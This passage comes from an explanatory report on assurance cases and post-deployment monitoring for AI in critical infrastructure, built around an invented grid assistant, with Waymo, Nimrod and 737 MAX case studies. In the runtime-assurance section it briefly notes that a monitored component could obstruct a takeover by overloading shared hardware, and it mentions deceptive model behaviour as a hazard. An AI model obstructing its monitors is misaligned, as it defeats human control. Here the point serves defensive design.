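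Other methods assign a degree of confidence to each item of evidence and calculate the resulting confidence in the claims it supports. *Certus* (2025) presents a language in which engineers express confidence in words such as "high". The language represents these words as fuzzy sets, in which membership is a matter of degree. Defeaters lower the confidence in the claims they attack, and a program checks the engineers' formulas against 12 rules for how this should work. Such rules can prevent absurd results, such as a new doubt increasing confidence, but they can't show that the initial judgements were right.

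Even a purely statistical calculation can be misleading. Suppose all three failure rates in the assistant's case were exactly at their limits. Each test would then have about a 5% chance of passing, and the chance of passing all three would be about 1 in 8,000. Other combinations of rates could also exceed the target, but the one most likely to pass all three tests would do so only about once in 5,000 attempts. The company could therefore report 99.98% confidence that it meets the target. But this figure depends entirely on assumption A1. As in the risk budget's example, wrong forecasts could cause both the check and the controllers to make errors. The true rate would then be far above the target, but tests that use correct forecasts would still pass.

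Numbers are more useful for judging single items of evidence, for which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend "confirmation measures" in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). One measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A model with one unsafe recommendation in 10,000 has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests, whereas a model with one in 1,000 has a 5% chance. Passing is about 15 times as likely for the better model. A certificate for the developer's quality-management system would be almost equally likely for both, so it adds hardly any support for G2.

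### Templates for AI safety cases

Writing every assurance case from scratch takes time, and inexperienced teams leave things out. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to develop reusable templates for AI assurance cases. They found that many cases claim a system is "no worse" than another without showing that the other is safe, and many don't state how good their evidence has to be. At most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring in operation.

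From this review they derived four patterns, each for a common problem:

- Developers discover some of the system's capabilities and hazards only by testing it.
- No one knows the right answers, so the system can only be compared with an existing one.
- The system keeps changing after approval.
- Several numerical thresholds apply and may conflict.

The congestion assistant would mainly need the pattern for changing systems, because its developer will retrain it as the grid grows. It needs the pattern for unknown answers less, because a power-flow calculation can identify an overload.

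Lee and colleagues tried the pattern for unknown answers on a government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the human and the AI gave inconsistent reviews 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The limit for inconsistent reviews was 5%, and Lee and colleagues concluded that the government could safely adopt the system.

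The evidence does not support a conclusion that strong. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small in a sample of this size to show an improvement. The 5% limit is also much too loose to show that the new process is at least as good as the old one, since a system with 4.9% inconsistency would have met it. And two reviewers can agree on the wrong score. The example shows how to set out an argument of this kind, but also that a completed template can easily make an argument look stronger than it is.

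### What AI developers can learn from safety practice

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models have also begun to adopt safety cases. Feakins and colleagues, whose background is in safety assurance, argue that these companies use the term but leave out much of the method. Most published examples justify releasing a finished model by showing that tests found no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, by contrast, an aircraft is considered safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

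They recommend familiar tools: a log of hazards, requirements derived from those hazards, a named person's explicit decision to accept the remaining risk, and the British ALARP principle. Their own example is an illustrative GSN diagram covering two dangers of advanced models, help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive behaviour, with separate branches for development, deployment and post-deployment. They have not tested it on a real model.

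The criticism also applies to the small case for the congestion assistant, whose evidence is almost entirely tests on the finished product. The developer could strengthen the case by explaining why it chose its training data and how it dealt with rare grid conditions. The written arguments from the AMLAS stages on data and learning could provide these explanations.

### Transparency, fairness and other properties

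GSN can also structure arguments about properties other than safety. SCSC intends its guidance for any property that needs assurance, and Lee and colleagues describe earlier work that puts ethical principles such as fairness and transparency at the top of the argument. The grid company could make "the assistant is trustworthy" its top goal and give each property a branch.

The branches affect one another. In the earlier example, the company allows short explanations for most proposals in the busiest half hours. This exception belongs in the transparency branch, but it also undermines the safety branch if the controllers in the simulator trial had full explanations throughout. Their 3.9% miss rate would then be weak evidence of how they would perform on a windy afternoon. Two teams working on separate branches could easily overlook the connection.

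Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases separate. There are practical reasons to do so, since a security team may have to revise its argument whenever someone discovers a new attack, and it can't publish every detail.

A workable arrangement would be a separate case for each property, with a short argument above them about how the properties conflict. Whenever the company relaxed a requirement, it would record in this top argument which other claims depend on that requirement and who accepted the compromise. This structure can hold all the properties but can't combine them into one total, because no amount of transparency compensates for an overloaded line.

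### Authors who look for confirmation

Nancy Leveson, whose accident model underlies STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember evidence for what one already believes. Someone asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. SCSC quotes her proposal that certification should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

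SCSC largely accepts the criticism but warns that looking only for danger would create the opposite bias. It suggests that a case should cover both the safe and the unsafe features of a system, much as a court hears both sides. It also argues that a case can succeed without proving its top claim. For example, the congestion assistant's case could show that the company cannot yet support the figure of 0.01 a year, which the people deciding on deployment need to know.

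Another reply is to search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to the search for hazards, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. These methods work only if somebody wants to find problems. A project team under pressure to deploy may list only the doubts it can already answer, so the company should give the counter-case to people who don't report to the project manager.

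### The Nimrod Review and paper safety

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

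Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*. The case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and warned that safety cases in general tend to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wants. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision already made.

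Defenders of safety cases can reply, probably correctly, that Nimrod had a bad one and that a careful analysis might have found the fuel and the hot pipe. But the bad case had passed through three organisations, and having an independent adviser was evidently not enough to stop it. The ministry responded by strengthening oversight. According to DE&S, its procurement organisation, one of the main results of the review was a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Some reformers wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected the idea.

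For the grid company, an assurance case that has never led to any change is a warning sign. If work on the argument led engineers to give the check its own data source, the case has already been useful. A reviewer has reason to be suspicious if work on the case began after the design was final and every goal turned out to be true.

### Whether assurance cases make systems safer

The evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents is thin. Much of the argument for using them in AI is that other safety-critical industries already do, as Feakins and colleagues point out, but widespread use doesn't prove that a method works. A NASA study listed by SCSC examined seven claimed benefits using more than 50 publications and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. Such sources can show what experts believe about safety cases, but not how many accidents safety cases have prevented.

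Better evidence is hard to get because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that introduces safety cases often changes its regulator, training and equipment at about the same time. Supporters can fairly reply that the same problem affects many accepted safety practices. They can also point to a more modest benefit, that an explicit argument is easier to criticise. For example, SMIRK's developers published the whole case, so outsiders can see that its results use a different limit from its specification.

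Researchers could test this benefit by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence about the congestion assistant, but giving only one group the structured argument. The evidence would contain ten planted faults, such as a missing type of test day. If the group with the argument found clearly more faults in the same time, a grid company would have a better reason to pay for an assurance case than the fact that nuclear plants have one.

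## Monitoring and reassessment after deployment

The congestion assistant's assurance case describes the grid, the model and the staff as they were on the day of approval. A year later there may be a new solar park, a different forecast supplier and controllers who no longer read the explanations. The case depends on assumptions about all of these, so someone has to keep checking them. All figures for the assistant are again invented.

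### Four activities called monitoring

| Activity | What it detects | How fast | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking inputs against the operating domain | Situations for which the company has no evidence | Seconds, before anyone sees the proposal | Errors inside the domain; false readings that look normal |
| Checking outputs against safety limits | Proposals that would break a limit | Seconds, before anyone acts | Harms for which nobody set a limit; missing proposals; errors in data that the check shares |
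| Tracking indicators over time | Gradual changes in the model, the grid or the staff | Weeks to years | Single rare failures; changes that cancel out in an average |
| Investigating incidents | Causes, including ones that nobody had listed | Days to months after the event | Anything that nobody noticed or reported |

A supplier who promises "continuous monitoring" may mean only one of these four activities, or none. Nirujan and colleagues point out that conventional IT measures, such as processor load and memory use, can stay normal while a model's performance declines. A grid company should therefore ask which of the four activities a contract covers and who responds to the results.

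An input check can work only as well as it describes the domain. If it compares each condition with its own limit, it will accept the Sunday in May with low load and two lines out. If it also looks for combinations missing from the test data, it can warn the controller or withhold the proposal. Such a check can also reject inputs it should accept, as SMIRK's second network did with images of the construction worker.

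### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. More solar power in the region would change the data. A new power line would change the relation, because the same switching action would then send power along different routes.

Software usually detects drift by calculating a statistical distance between recent data and the training data. Nirujan and colleagues describe a framework called Augur that introduces artificial drift during development and records which of the many possible distances follow the loss of performance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence could give an early indication, while the energy distance accumulated evidence of lasting decline more steadily. A developer therefore has to choose the measure for the application.

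The amount of data matters as much as the measure. One cybersecurity system in the same review handled 2,300 requests a second and detected drift within 18 seconds, or about 41,000 requests. The congestion assistant would take 20 years to make that many recommendations. The company can detect drift in its grid measurements quickly because they arrive all day, but drift in the quality of the recommendations will take much longer to detect.

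Drift measures can also miss important combinations of conditions. Suppose low load and double outages are each as common this year as in the training data, but 60 of the 2,000 recommendations were made when both occurred together, a combination absent from the training data. A program that compares each condition separately would report no drift.

When an alarm sounds, the cause is seldom clear from the alarm itself. The load figures may have shifted because winter has come or because a software update changed the units in one data feed. Retraining is sometimes sensible after a seasonal change but would be harmful after a change of units. Nirujan and colleagues warn that unexplained alarms also contribute to alert fatigue, and they describe a method that uses a causal map of the system to trace a shift to its probable source.

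### Runtime assurance

When an output check blocks a dangerous action, something else still has to perform the task. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks a complex component and switches control to a simple, verified backup when the system gets close to a limit. The US Air Force has used this design in F-16 fighters since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, software takes over from the pilot, levels the wings and pulls up. The pilot is the complex component in this case, but the design works the same way for a trained model.

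The advantage is that nobody has to verify the complex component, but the guarantee depends on several conditions. For example, suppose an AI component drives an empty train at 5 metres per second towards a buffer stop in a depot, and the backup can only brake. If the backup reacts in one second and the train then slows by 1 m/s every second, the train covers 5 metres before braking and 12.5 while braking. The backup must therefore take over at least 17.5 metres from the buffer.

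- *The backup must be able to prevent the harm from every state in which it takes over.* On wet rails the train may slow by only 0.5 m/s every second. It then needs 30 metres, and after a takeover at 17.5 metres it would hit the buffer at 3.5 m/s.
- *The monitor's measurements must be accurate, or the margin must cover their error.* If the position is wrong by 10 metres, the takeover may come 10 metres too late.
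- *The complex component must not be able to obstruct the takeover.* It could do so by overloading a computer that it shares with the monitor.
- *A simple program must be able to measure the distance to the danger.* The buffer stop has a known position, but a person on the track does not. A monitor that looked for people would need a trained model of its own, and the guarantee would then depend on that model.

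The congestion assistant has only the monitoring half of this design. Its power-flow check can block a proposal, but the original line then stays overloaded. The controller has to find another solution, and nobody has verified that she always can in the time available. A better backup might be a conventional program that reduces solar output until the line's current is below its limit. The program would need its own measurement of that current, because a wrong coupler position in the shared grid data would defeat both the model and the monitor.

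### Indicators tied to claims

Operators in a control room can measure hundreds of quantities, but most reveal little about safety. UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, helps them choose by calling for safety performance indicators, each of which has a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim may be false, and someone has to investigate. The number of hours the assistant saves each month measures performance, but it is not a safety performance indicator because no safety claim depends on it.

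The assistant advises people and is not autonomous, so the standard wouldn't apply to it directly. The company can still use the method for its own case.

| Claim or assumption | Monitoring indicator | Threshold for a review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant works within its operating domain | Recommendations in combinations of conditions missing from the tests | One |
| At most 1 in 1,000 recommendations is unsafe | Unsafe recommendations per year | Four |
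| The check misses at most 5% of these | Unsafe recommendations that passed the check | One |
| The check's data are independent and correct | Difference between calculated and measured line loading after switching | 5% on any line |
| Controllers miss at most 10% of the rest | Missed test proposals, out of 240 inserted per year | More than 24 |

The budget allows 0.1 unsafe recommendations a year to pass the check, so one will pass in about 10% of years even if everything works as planned. Two in one year would happen by chance only about once in 200 years. Any unsafe recommendation that passes deserves a review, because the check is the last step before the controller.

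### How many unsafe recommendations should trigger action

A program recalculates every proposal the next day with measured loads and confirmed coupler positions, because a count of blocked proposals would leave out the unsafe ones that the check missed. Under its budget, the company expects 2 unsafe recommendations a year. Some years will have more by chance, so the company needs a threshold that the count is unlikely to reach unless something has changed.

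If unsafe recommendations occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* in one year:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

If events follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2 a year, the probability of 5 or fewer in a year is 98.3%, so 6 or more occur in 1.7% of years. If the true rate has tripled to 6 a year, the probability of 5 or fewer is 44.6%, and the probability of 6 or more is about 55%.

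| Trigger (count in one year) | False alarm, if the rate is still 2 | Detection, if the rate is now 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or more | 14.3% | 84.9% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | 71.5% |
| 6 or more | 1.7% | 55.4% |
| 7 or more | 0.5% | 39.4% |

A trigger of 6 therefore misses a tripled rate in almost half of all years, and the company would take 1.8 years on average to respond. Counting over two years with a trigger of 9 raises detection to 85% with 2% false alarms, but requires a two-year wait. A more practical solution is to use two triggers. Four unsafe recommendations start a review, and an unnecessary review once every seven years is acceptable. If there are six, the company withdraws the assistant from the affected conditions and reopens the assessment.

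The delay may matter less than it seems, because even a tripled rate means 0.03 unsafe actions a year, or about 0.05 over 1.8 years. This assumes that the check and the controllers still work as budgeted. The danger is greater if whatever made the model worse, such as a poor forecast, has weakened them too.

The calculation is also wrong if unsafe recommendations cluster. Suppose they come in groups of three, because one wrong forecast affects a whole afternoon. The company should then expect an average of two thirds of a group a year, and two groups are enough to reach 6. Even if the underlying rate has not changed, that happens in 14% of years. The company should therefore count separate causes as well as separate proposals.

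Near misses can reveal a change sooner because there are more of them. Suppose 40 proposals a year, or 10 a quarter, leave a neighbouring line above 95% of its limit without overloading it. If 20 or more in a quarter trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in a year is 1.4%, similar to that for the yearly count. If near misses tripled along with unsafe recommendations, the company would have a 98% chance of noticing within the first quarter.

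That condition needs evidence, because near misses may also rise when demand grows and all lines run closer to their limits. Near misses would not rise if a sensor reported an open coupler as closed, since the program would calculate comfortable margins for the wrong network. Comparing calculated and measured loadings could reveal that error minutes after a switching action, too late for that action but in time for the next.

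A fast alarm is useful only if the company can also act fast. Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI in critical infrastructure partly by the time from detection to containment. The company can contain the assistant in a minute if controllers can still plan switching themselves, but if they have lost that skill, it may hesitate for weeks before acting.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates the best-documented safety-critical AI system in wide use. By its own figures, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 compared with 3.77), and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

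Independent researchers found similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and reports an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

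Neither comparison covers freeways. Waymo's includes only surface streets because the company has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the institute's study period, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which also reports that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways.

The Washington Times (2026) reported 13 cases in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones, six around Phoenix in April and seven around San Francisco on 18 May. According to the recall report, the software failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. It had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year, according to Potter's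 *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The problem came back, with 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to the recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) describes two episodes that led the state to act. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure, and the next day a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" until the company shows that it has corrected the faults. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

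Waymo also issued two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions at an intersection and then had its view of the officer blocked. Few teams would have listed that scenario before an incident revealed it. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

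Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they do not raise its injury-crash rate. The published rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes. Even if each of the 24 construction-zone and closed-lane incidents had added another, the rate over the same distance would be 0.76 per million miles, still 80% below the human figure. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still lack a basic ability on one type of road, where a mistake could kill a construction worker.

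A bad software release is also slow to show up in the average, because Waymo pools all its releases. At the present rate, a new release should have about 3 injury crashes in its first 5 million miles. A release twice as dangerous would have about 7, but about 1 in 20 releases with the average crash rate would also have 7 or more by chance. Waymo uses a separate safety case, not the pooled figures, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

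California's restriction on Waymo's freeway service seems justified, because nobody has shown that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, and the incidents recurred after a recall meant to end them. The restriction also left the city service, for which the evidence is strong, untouched. One can still argue that California overreacted, since Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, and a passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may ride with a human driver who is more likely to crash. A grid company could similarly withdraw its assistant from double outages and keep it in use on other days.

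### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set up post-market monitoring in proportion to the risks. They must have a written plan and must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life to judge whether it still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include interaction with other AI systems. The Act sets no thresholds, so a provider could meet the duty with a yearly count and a trigger of 20.

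Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority. These are malfunctions or other incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

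The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

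The definition covers only harm that has happened, so neither an unsafe proposal that the check blocks nor a near miss is reportable. It is also debatable whether a two-hour blackout is "irreversible". A regulator who relied only on these reports would not find out about six unsafe recommendations in a year, so a grid company has good reason to require near-miss data in its contract with the developer.

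### Changes that reopen the assessment

A correction is a change to the system and needs evidence that it works. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that could set off again before a stopped school bus had turned off its flashing lights, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. All the affected cars had received an update. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations it knows of happened after the update.

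For the congestion assistant, the amount of work depends on what has changed.

| Change | Evidence that probably still holds | Evidence the company needs again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining on newer data for the same region | Hazard analysis; independence of the check's data | Tests of the model, the check and the controllers |
| Ten more substations | Little beyond the developer's general methods | Everything from the hazard analysis onwards |
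| A supplier's new forecasting model | Tests that used measured data | Tests that used forecasts, and tests of how the safeguards fail together |

The check should be tested again after retraining, even though nobody has altered it, because its 5% miss rate applies to the old model's unsafe recommendations. The new model may make fewer errors, but they may be of a kind that the check and the controllers miss more often.

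The operating conditions can also change while the software stays the same, as they did when planners moved double outages to Sundays. People are most likely to notice such a change through the input check.

A supplier's update is the hardest change to detect, because the grid company may learn of it only from odd results. Thapa and colleagues add that an attacker could tamper with an update before it reaches the company. A supplier with many customers could also pass the same fault to several grids at once. The company therefore needs advance notice of every new version and the right to keep using the old one while it tests the new one.

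### Substantial modification and plans approved in advance

The AI Act requires the provider to repeat the conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change made after the system has been placed on the market or put into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

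Using the assistant to decide where to build new lines would change its purpose and so meet the legal definition. An unplanned retraining that raised the rate of unsafe recommendations would probably meet it too. The new Sunday outages would not, because nobody has modified the system. The company therefore can't use that definition to decide whether its evidence is still valid.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken the idea of planned changes further for medical devices that contain AI. Congress gave the agency explicit authority in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make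 those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

A grid company and its developer could write a similar plan into their contract. It might allow one retraining a year for the same 40 substations. Each new version would have to complete 2,995 new test cases without an unsafe recommendation and run for a month in shadow mode. The test cases would include a representative share of Sundays with double outages. The company would keep the old version ready so that it could switch back quickly. The plan would not cover new substations, new inputs or any direct control of switches.

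Such a plan saves time, but it also gives a bad model more chances to pass. Suppose the developer trains five versions that each make one unsafe recommendation in 1,000, and so each has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests each version on new cases and releases the first that passes, the chance of releasing one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the developer to report the failed ones.

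## Handing evidence from one stage or organisation to the next

A plan for retraining the congestion assistant can require 2,995 test cases without an unsafe recommendation. The developer runs the tests and the grid company relies on them, so this requirement protects the grid only if both agree on what "unsafe" means and which days the cases should represent. Even a single team can lose this kind of knowledge, as when SMIRK's developers specified a limit of 1% for one kind of error and then judged their results against 3%.

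### What a hand-off contains

A hand-off is the transfer of results, assumptions and open risks from one stage or organisation to the next. A sound hand-off has six parts, which the table illustrates for the developer's test result, using invented details.

| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Result | No unsafe recommendation in 2,995 tests of version 3 |
| Conditions | The stated operating domain; errors counted before the power-flow check |
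| Assumptions | Coupler positions are correct; next year's days resemble the test days |
| Open risks | Only 30 tests cover low load with two lines out |
| Owner | The grid company's head of operational planning |
| Event that sends it back | A new line, forecast supplier or model version |

The hand-off is complete only when someone at the grid company has compared the conditions with its own grid and has accepted or refused the open risks. Delivering documents is not enough, because the developer can send a 400-page report that contains all of this and the grid company can file it unread. One way to check is to ask the owner what would make the result invalid. If the owner can't answer, the hand-off is not complete.

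Traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to the hazard behind it and forward to the tests, claims and indicators that depend on it. Software can store these links and flag missing ones, but it can't detect when two linked documents use the same number to mean different things.

Hand-off records add paperwork to a process that already produces too much of it, but the company can limit them to results on which a safety claim depends. The small assurance case for the assistant uses four items of evidence, so it would need only four one-page records.

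### From concept to operation and back

| From → to | Content | What the receiver must check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure operator's planners → hazard analysts | Purpose, boundaries and operating domain | Whether outsiders, such as a neighbouring grid company, can change the conditions |
| Hazard analysts → developer | Safety requirements, tolerable rates and the other safeguards they assume | Whether each requirement is testable, and at which point errors count |
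| Developer's training team → independent testers | Model version, data log and known weaknesses | Whether the test cases are new to the developers and match the operating domain |
| Developer → infrastructure operator | Test results, limits of use and expected errors | Whether its own grid, data and workload match the tested conditions |
| Infrastructure operator → regulator or internal safety board | Assurance case and residual risks | Which claims rest on assumptions alone |
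| Project team → control room | Limits of use, warnings and fallback procedure | Whether controllers can apply them in a simulator on a busy day |
| Control room → developer and safety engineers | Unsafe recommendations, near misses and changed conditions | Which requirement, test or claim no longer holds |
| Developer → infrastructure operator, after a change | The new version and a list of the evidence it affects | Which claims still rest on tests of the old version |

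The flow of information from the control room back to the developer is probably the easiest to neglect, because no launch date depends on it. The people who notice a change also may not know that it matters. Moving double outages to Sundays was an ordinary scheduling decision for the planners, who could not tell from their work that a model's test results depended on it. The owner of the test result should therefore receive the outage plan every time it changes.

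### One in 1,000, from budget to alarm

The rate of one unsafe recommendation in 1,000, invented like all the assistant's figures, starts as a limit in the risk budget. With 2,000 recommendations a year, it allows 2 unsafe ones, which the check and the controller reduce to 0.01 unsafe actions a year. The budget has to pass on the yearly volume, the definition of "unsafe" and the point of measurement along with the rate.

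Suppose the hand-off to the developer omits the point of measurement. The developer tests the model and the power-flow check together, as the customer will use them, and counts only the unsafe recommendations that get through. Because the check stops 95% of them, a model that makes one unsafe recommendation in 50 would meet the limit:

1/50 × 5% = 1/1,000

In service, this model would make 40 unsafe recommendations a year. Two would pass the check, and controllers would miss 10% of those and carry them out. That is 0.2 a year, 20 times the target. Both organisations would have "1 in 1,000" in their documents, and a traceability program would show an unbroken link between the documents.

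If the developer understands the limit correctly, the test target is 2,995 cases without a failure. Passing the test supports the limit only with 95% confidence and for a particular mix of test days, so the confidence level and the mix should accompany the result.

In the assurance case, the result supports the goal that at most 1 in 1,000 recommendations is unsafe. If the case includes only the word "passed" from the test report, the people who approve the assistant never see the doubt recorded there about Sundays with low load and two lines out of service.

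For monitoring, the company multiplies the rate by the yearly volume, expects 2 unsafe recommendations a year, and sets triggers at 4 and 6. These triggers suit only a volume of about 2,000 recommendations a year. If the company extends the assistant's use to 6,000 a year, a model exactly at its limit will make 6 unsafe recommendations on average and reach the upper trigger in 55% of years. The company would still have reason to act, even though the model would be no worse, because the expected number of unsafe actions would have tripled to 0.03.

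The opposite change is more dangerous. Suppose the company restricts the assistant to 500 recommendations a year and the model's error rate triples. The expected count is only 1.5 a year, so the chance of reaching even the lower trigger in that time is below 7%. Whoever changes the volume has to recalculate the triggers, and can do so only if the record includes how they were derived.

If the count is high, the figure goes back to its source for revision. Six unsafe recommendations out of 2,000 imply a true rate of at least 1.3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. That contradicts both the claim in the assurance case and the first line of the risk budget. Four imply a rate of at least 0.7 in 1,000, which is compatible with the limit, so a review is enough.

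### The Boeing 737 MAX

A failed hand-off can be fatal even in a system without AI. The Boeing 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the aircraft on 8 March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

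In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In 2016 Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could trigger MCAS, which could activate again after the pilots had countered it.

The safety assessment relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond, which federal guidelines assumed they would do within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports the congressional finding that Boeing concealed this result from the FAA and did not tell pilots that MCAS existed.

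A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, was concerned that the pilots' responses in both accidents did not match the responses assumed in Boeing's hazard assessments (*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, 2019). One reason is that Boeing's tests for those assessments activated MCAS by itself, whereas a failed sensor also sets off several other warnings at the same time.

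The early assessment depended on the limit of 0.6 degrees, so raising that limit should have reopened the whole assessment, including the assumption about reaction time. The test pilot's ten-second reaction time was an open risk that the FAA needed to know about. Some information did pass between the organisations but did not reach everyone who needed it. FAA flight-test staff knew that MCAS had gained authority, but key certification engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training did not.

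*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The NTSB's criticism is narrower but includes the rules, since FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear directions on how to justify them. Better hand-offs would have exposed the weakness, but someone would still have had to fix it by ending the reliance on a single sensor.

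The controllers' 10% miss rate plays the same role for the congestion assistant as the four seconds did for MCAS. If the developer lets the assistant propose sequences of four switching actions instead of one, controllers have more to check and each mistake can do more damage. The company therefore can't reuse a miss rate measured on single actions.

### What the EU AI Act makes the developer hand over

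The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to pass some evidence to infrastructure operators, but much of what developers must produce does not have to reach the operator.

| Article | The developer's duty | What the infrastructure operator receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the life cycle; test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance | Information on risks and, where appropriate, training |
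| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data that suit the setting of use | Relevant information about the data, where appropriate |
| 11 | Write technical documentation and keep it up to date | No automatic right to it; it serves authorities and assessors |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events | Where relevant, a description of how to collect and interpret the logs |
| 13 | Supply instructions for use | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures, planned changes and maintenance |
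| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The declared accuracy levels and metrics |

Article 13 governs most of this hand-off. Schnitzer and colleagues count 16 requirements in it and classify 14 as duties to document something. They classify all 18 of the requirements they find in Article 9 as prescribing processes. A developer could therefore comply by delivering good instructions, even if nobody at the grid company compares them with the local grid. The instructions must state accuracy, but a grid company could not tell from an average of 99.9% that only 30 tests covered the difficult Sundays. It has grounds to ask for this detail, because Article 13 also requires the instructions to include known circumstances that may affect accuracy.

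Article 26 sets out the operator's duties. The operator must use the system according to the instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the congestion assistant, the grid company would be responsible for the sensors that report coupler positions. The operator must also monitor the system in use. If it has reason to think that use in line with the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authority and suspend use. Before introducing the system in a workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

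The operator must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This minimum is too short for the assistant, because its triggers count unsafe recommendations over a year. The rest of the exchange covers human oversight under Article 14, monitoring under Article 72 and incident reports under Article 73.

### When AI in infrastructure is a safety component

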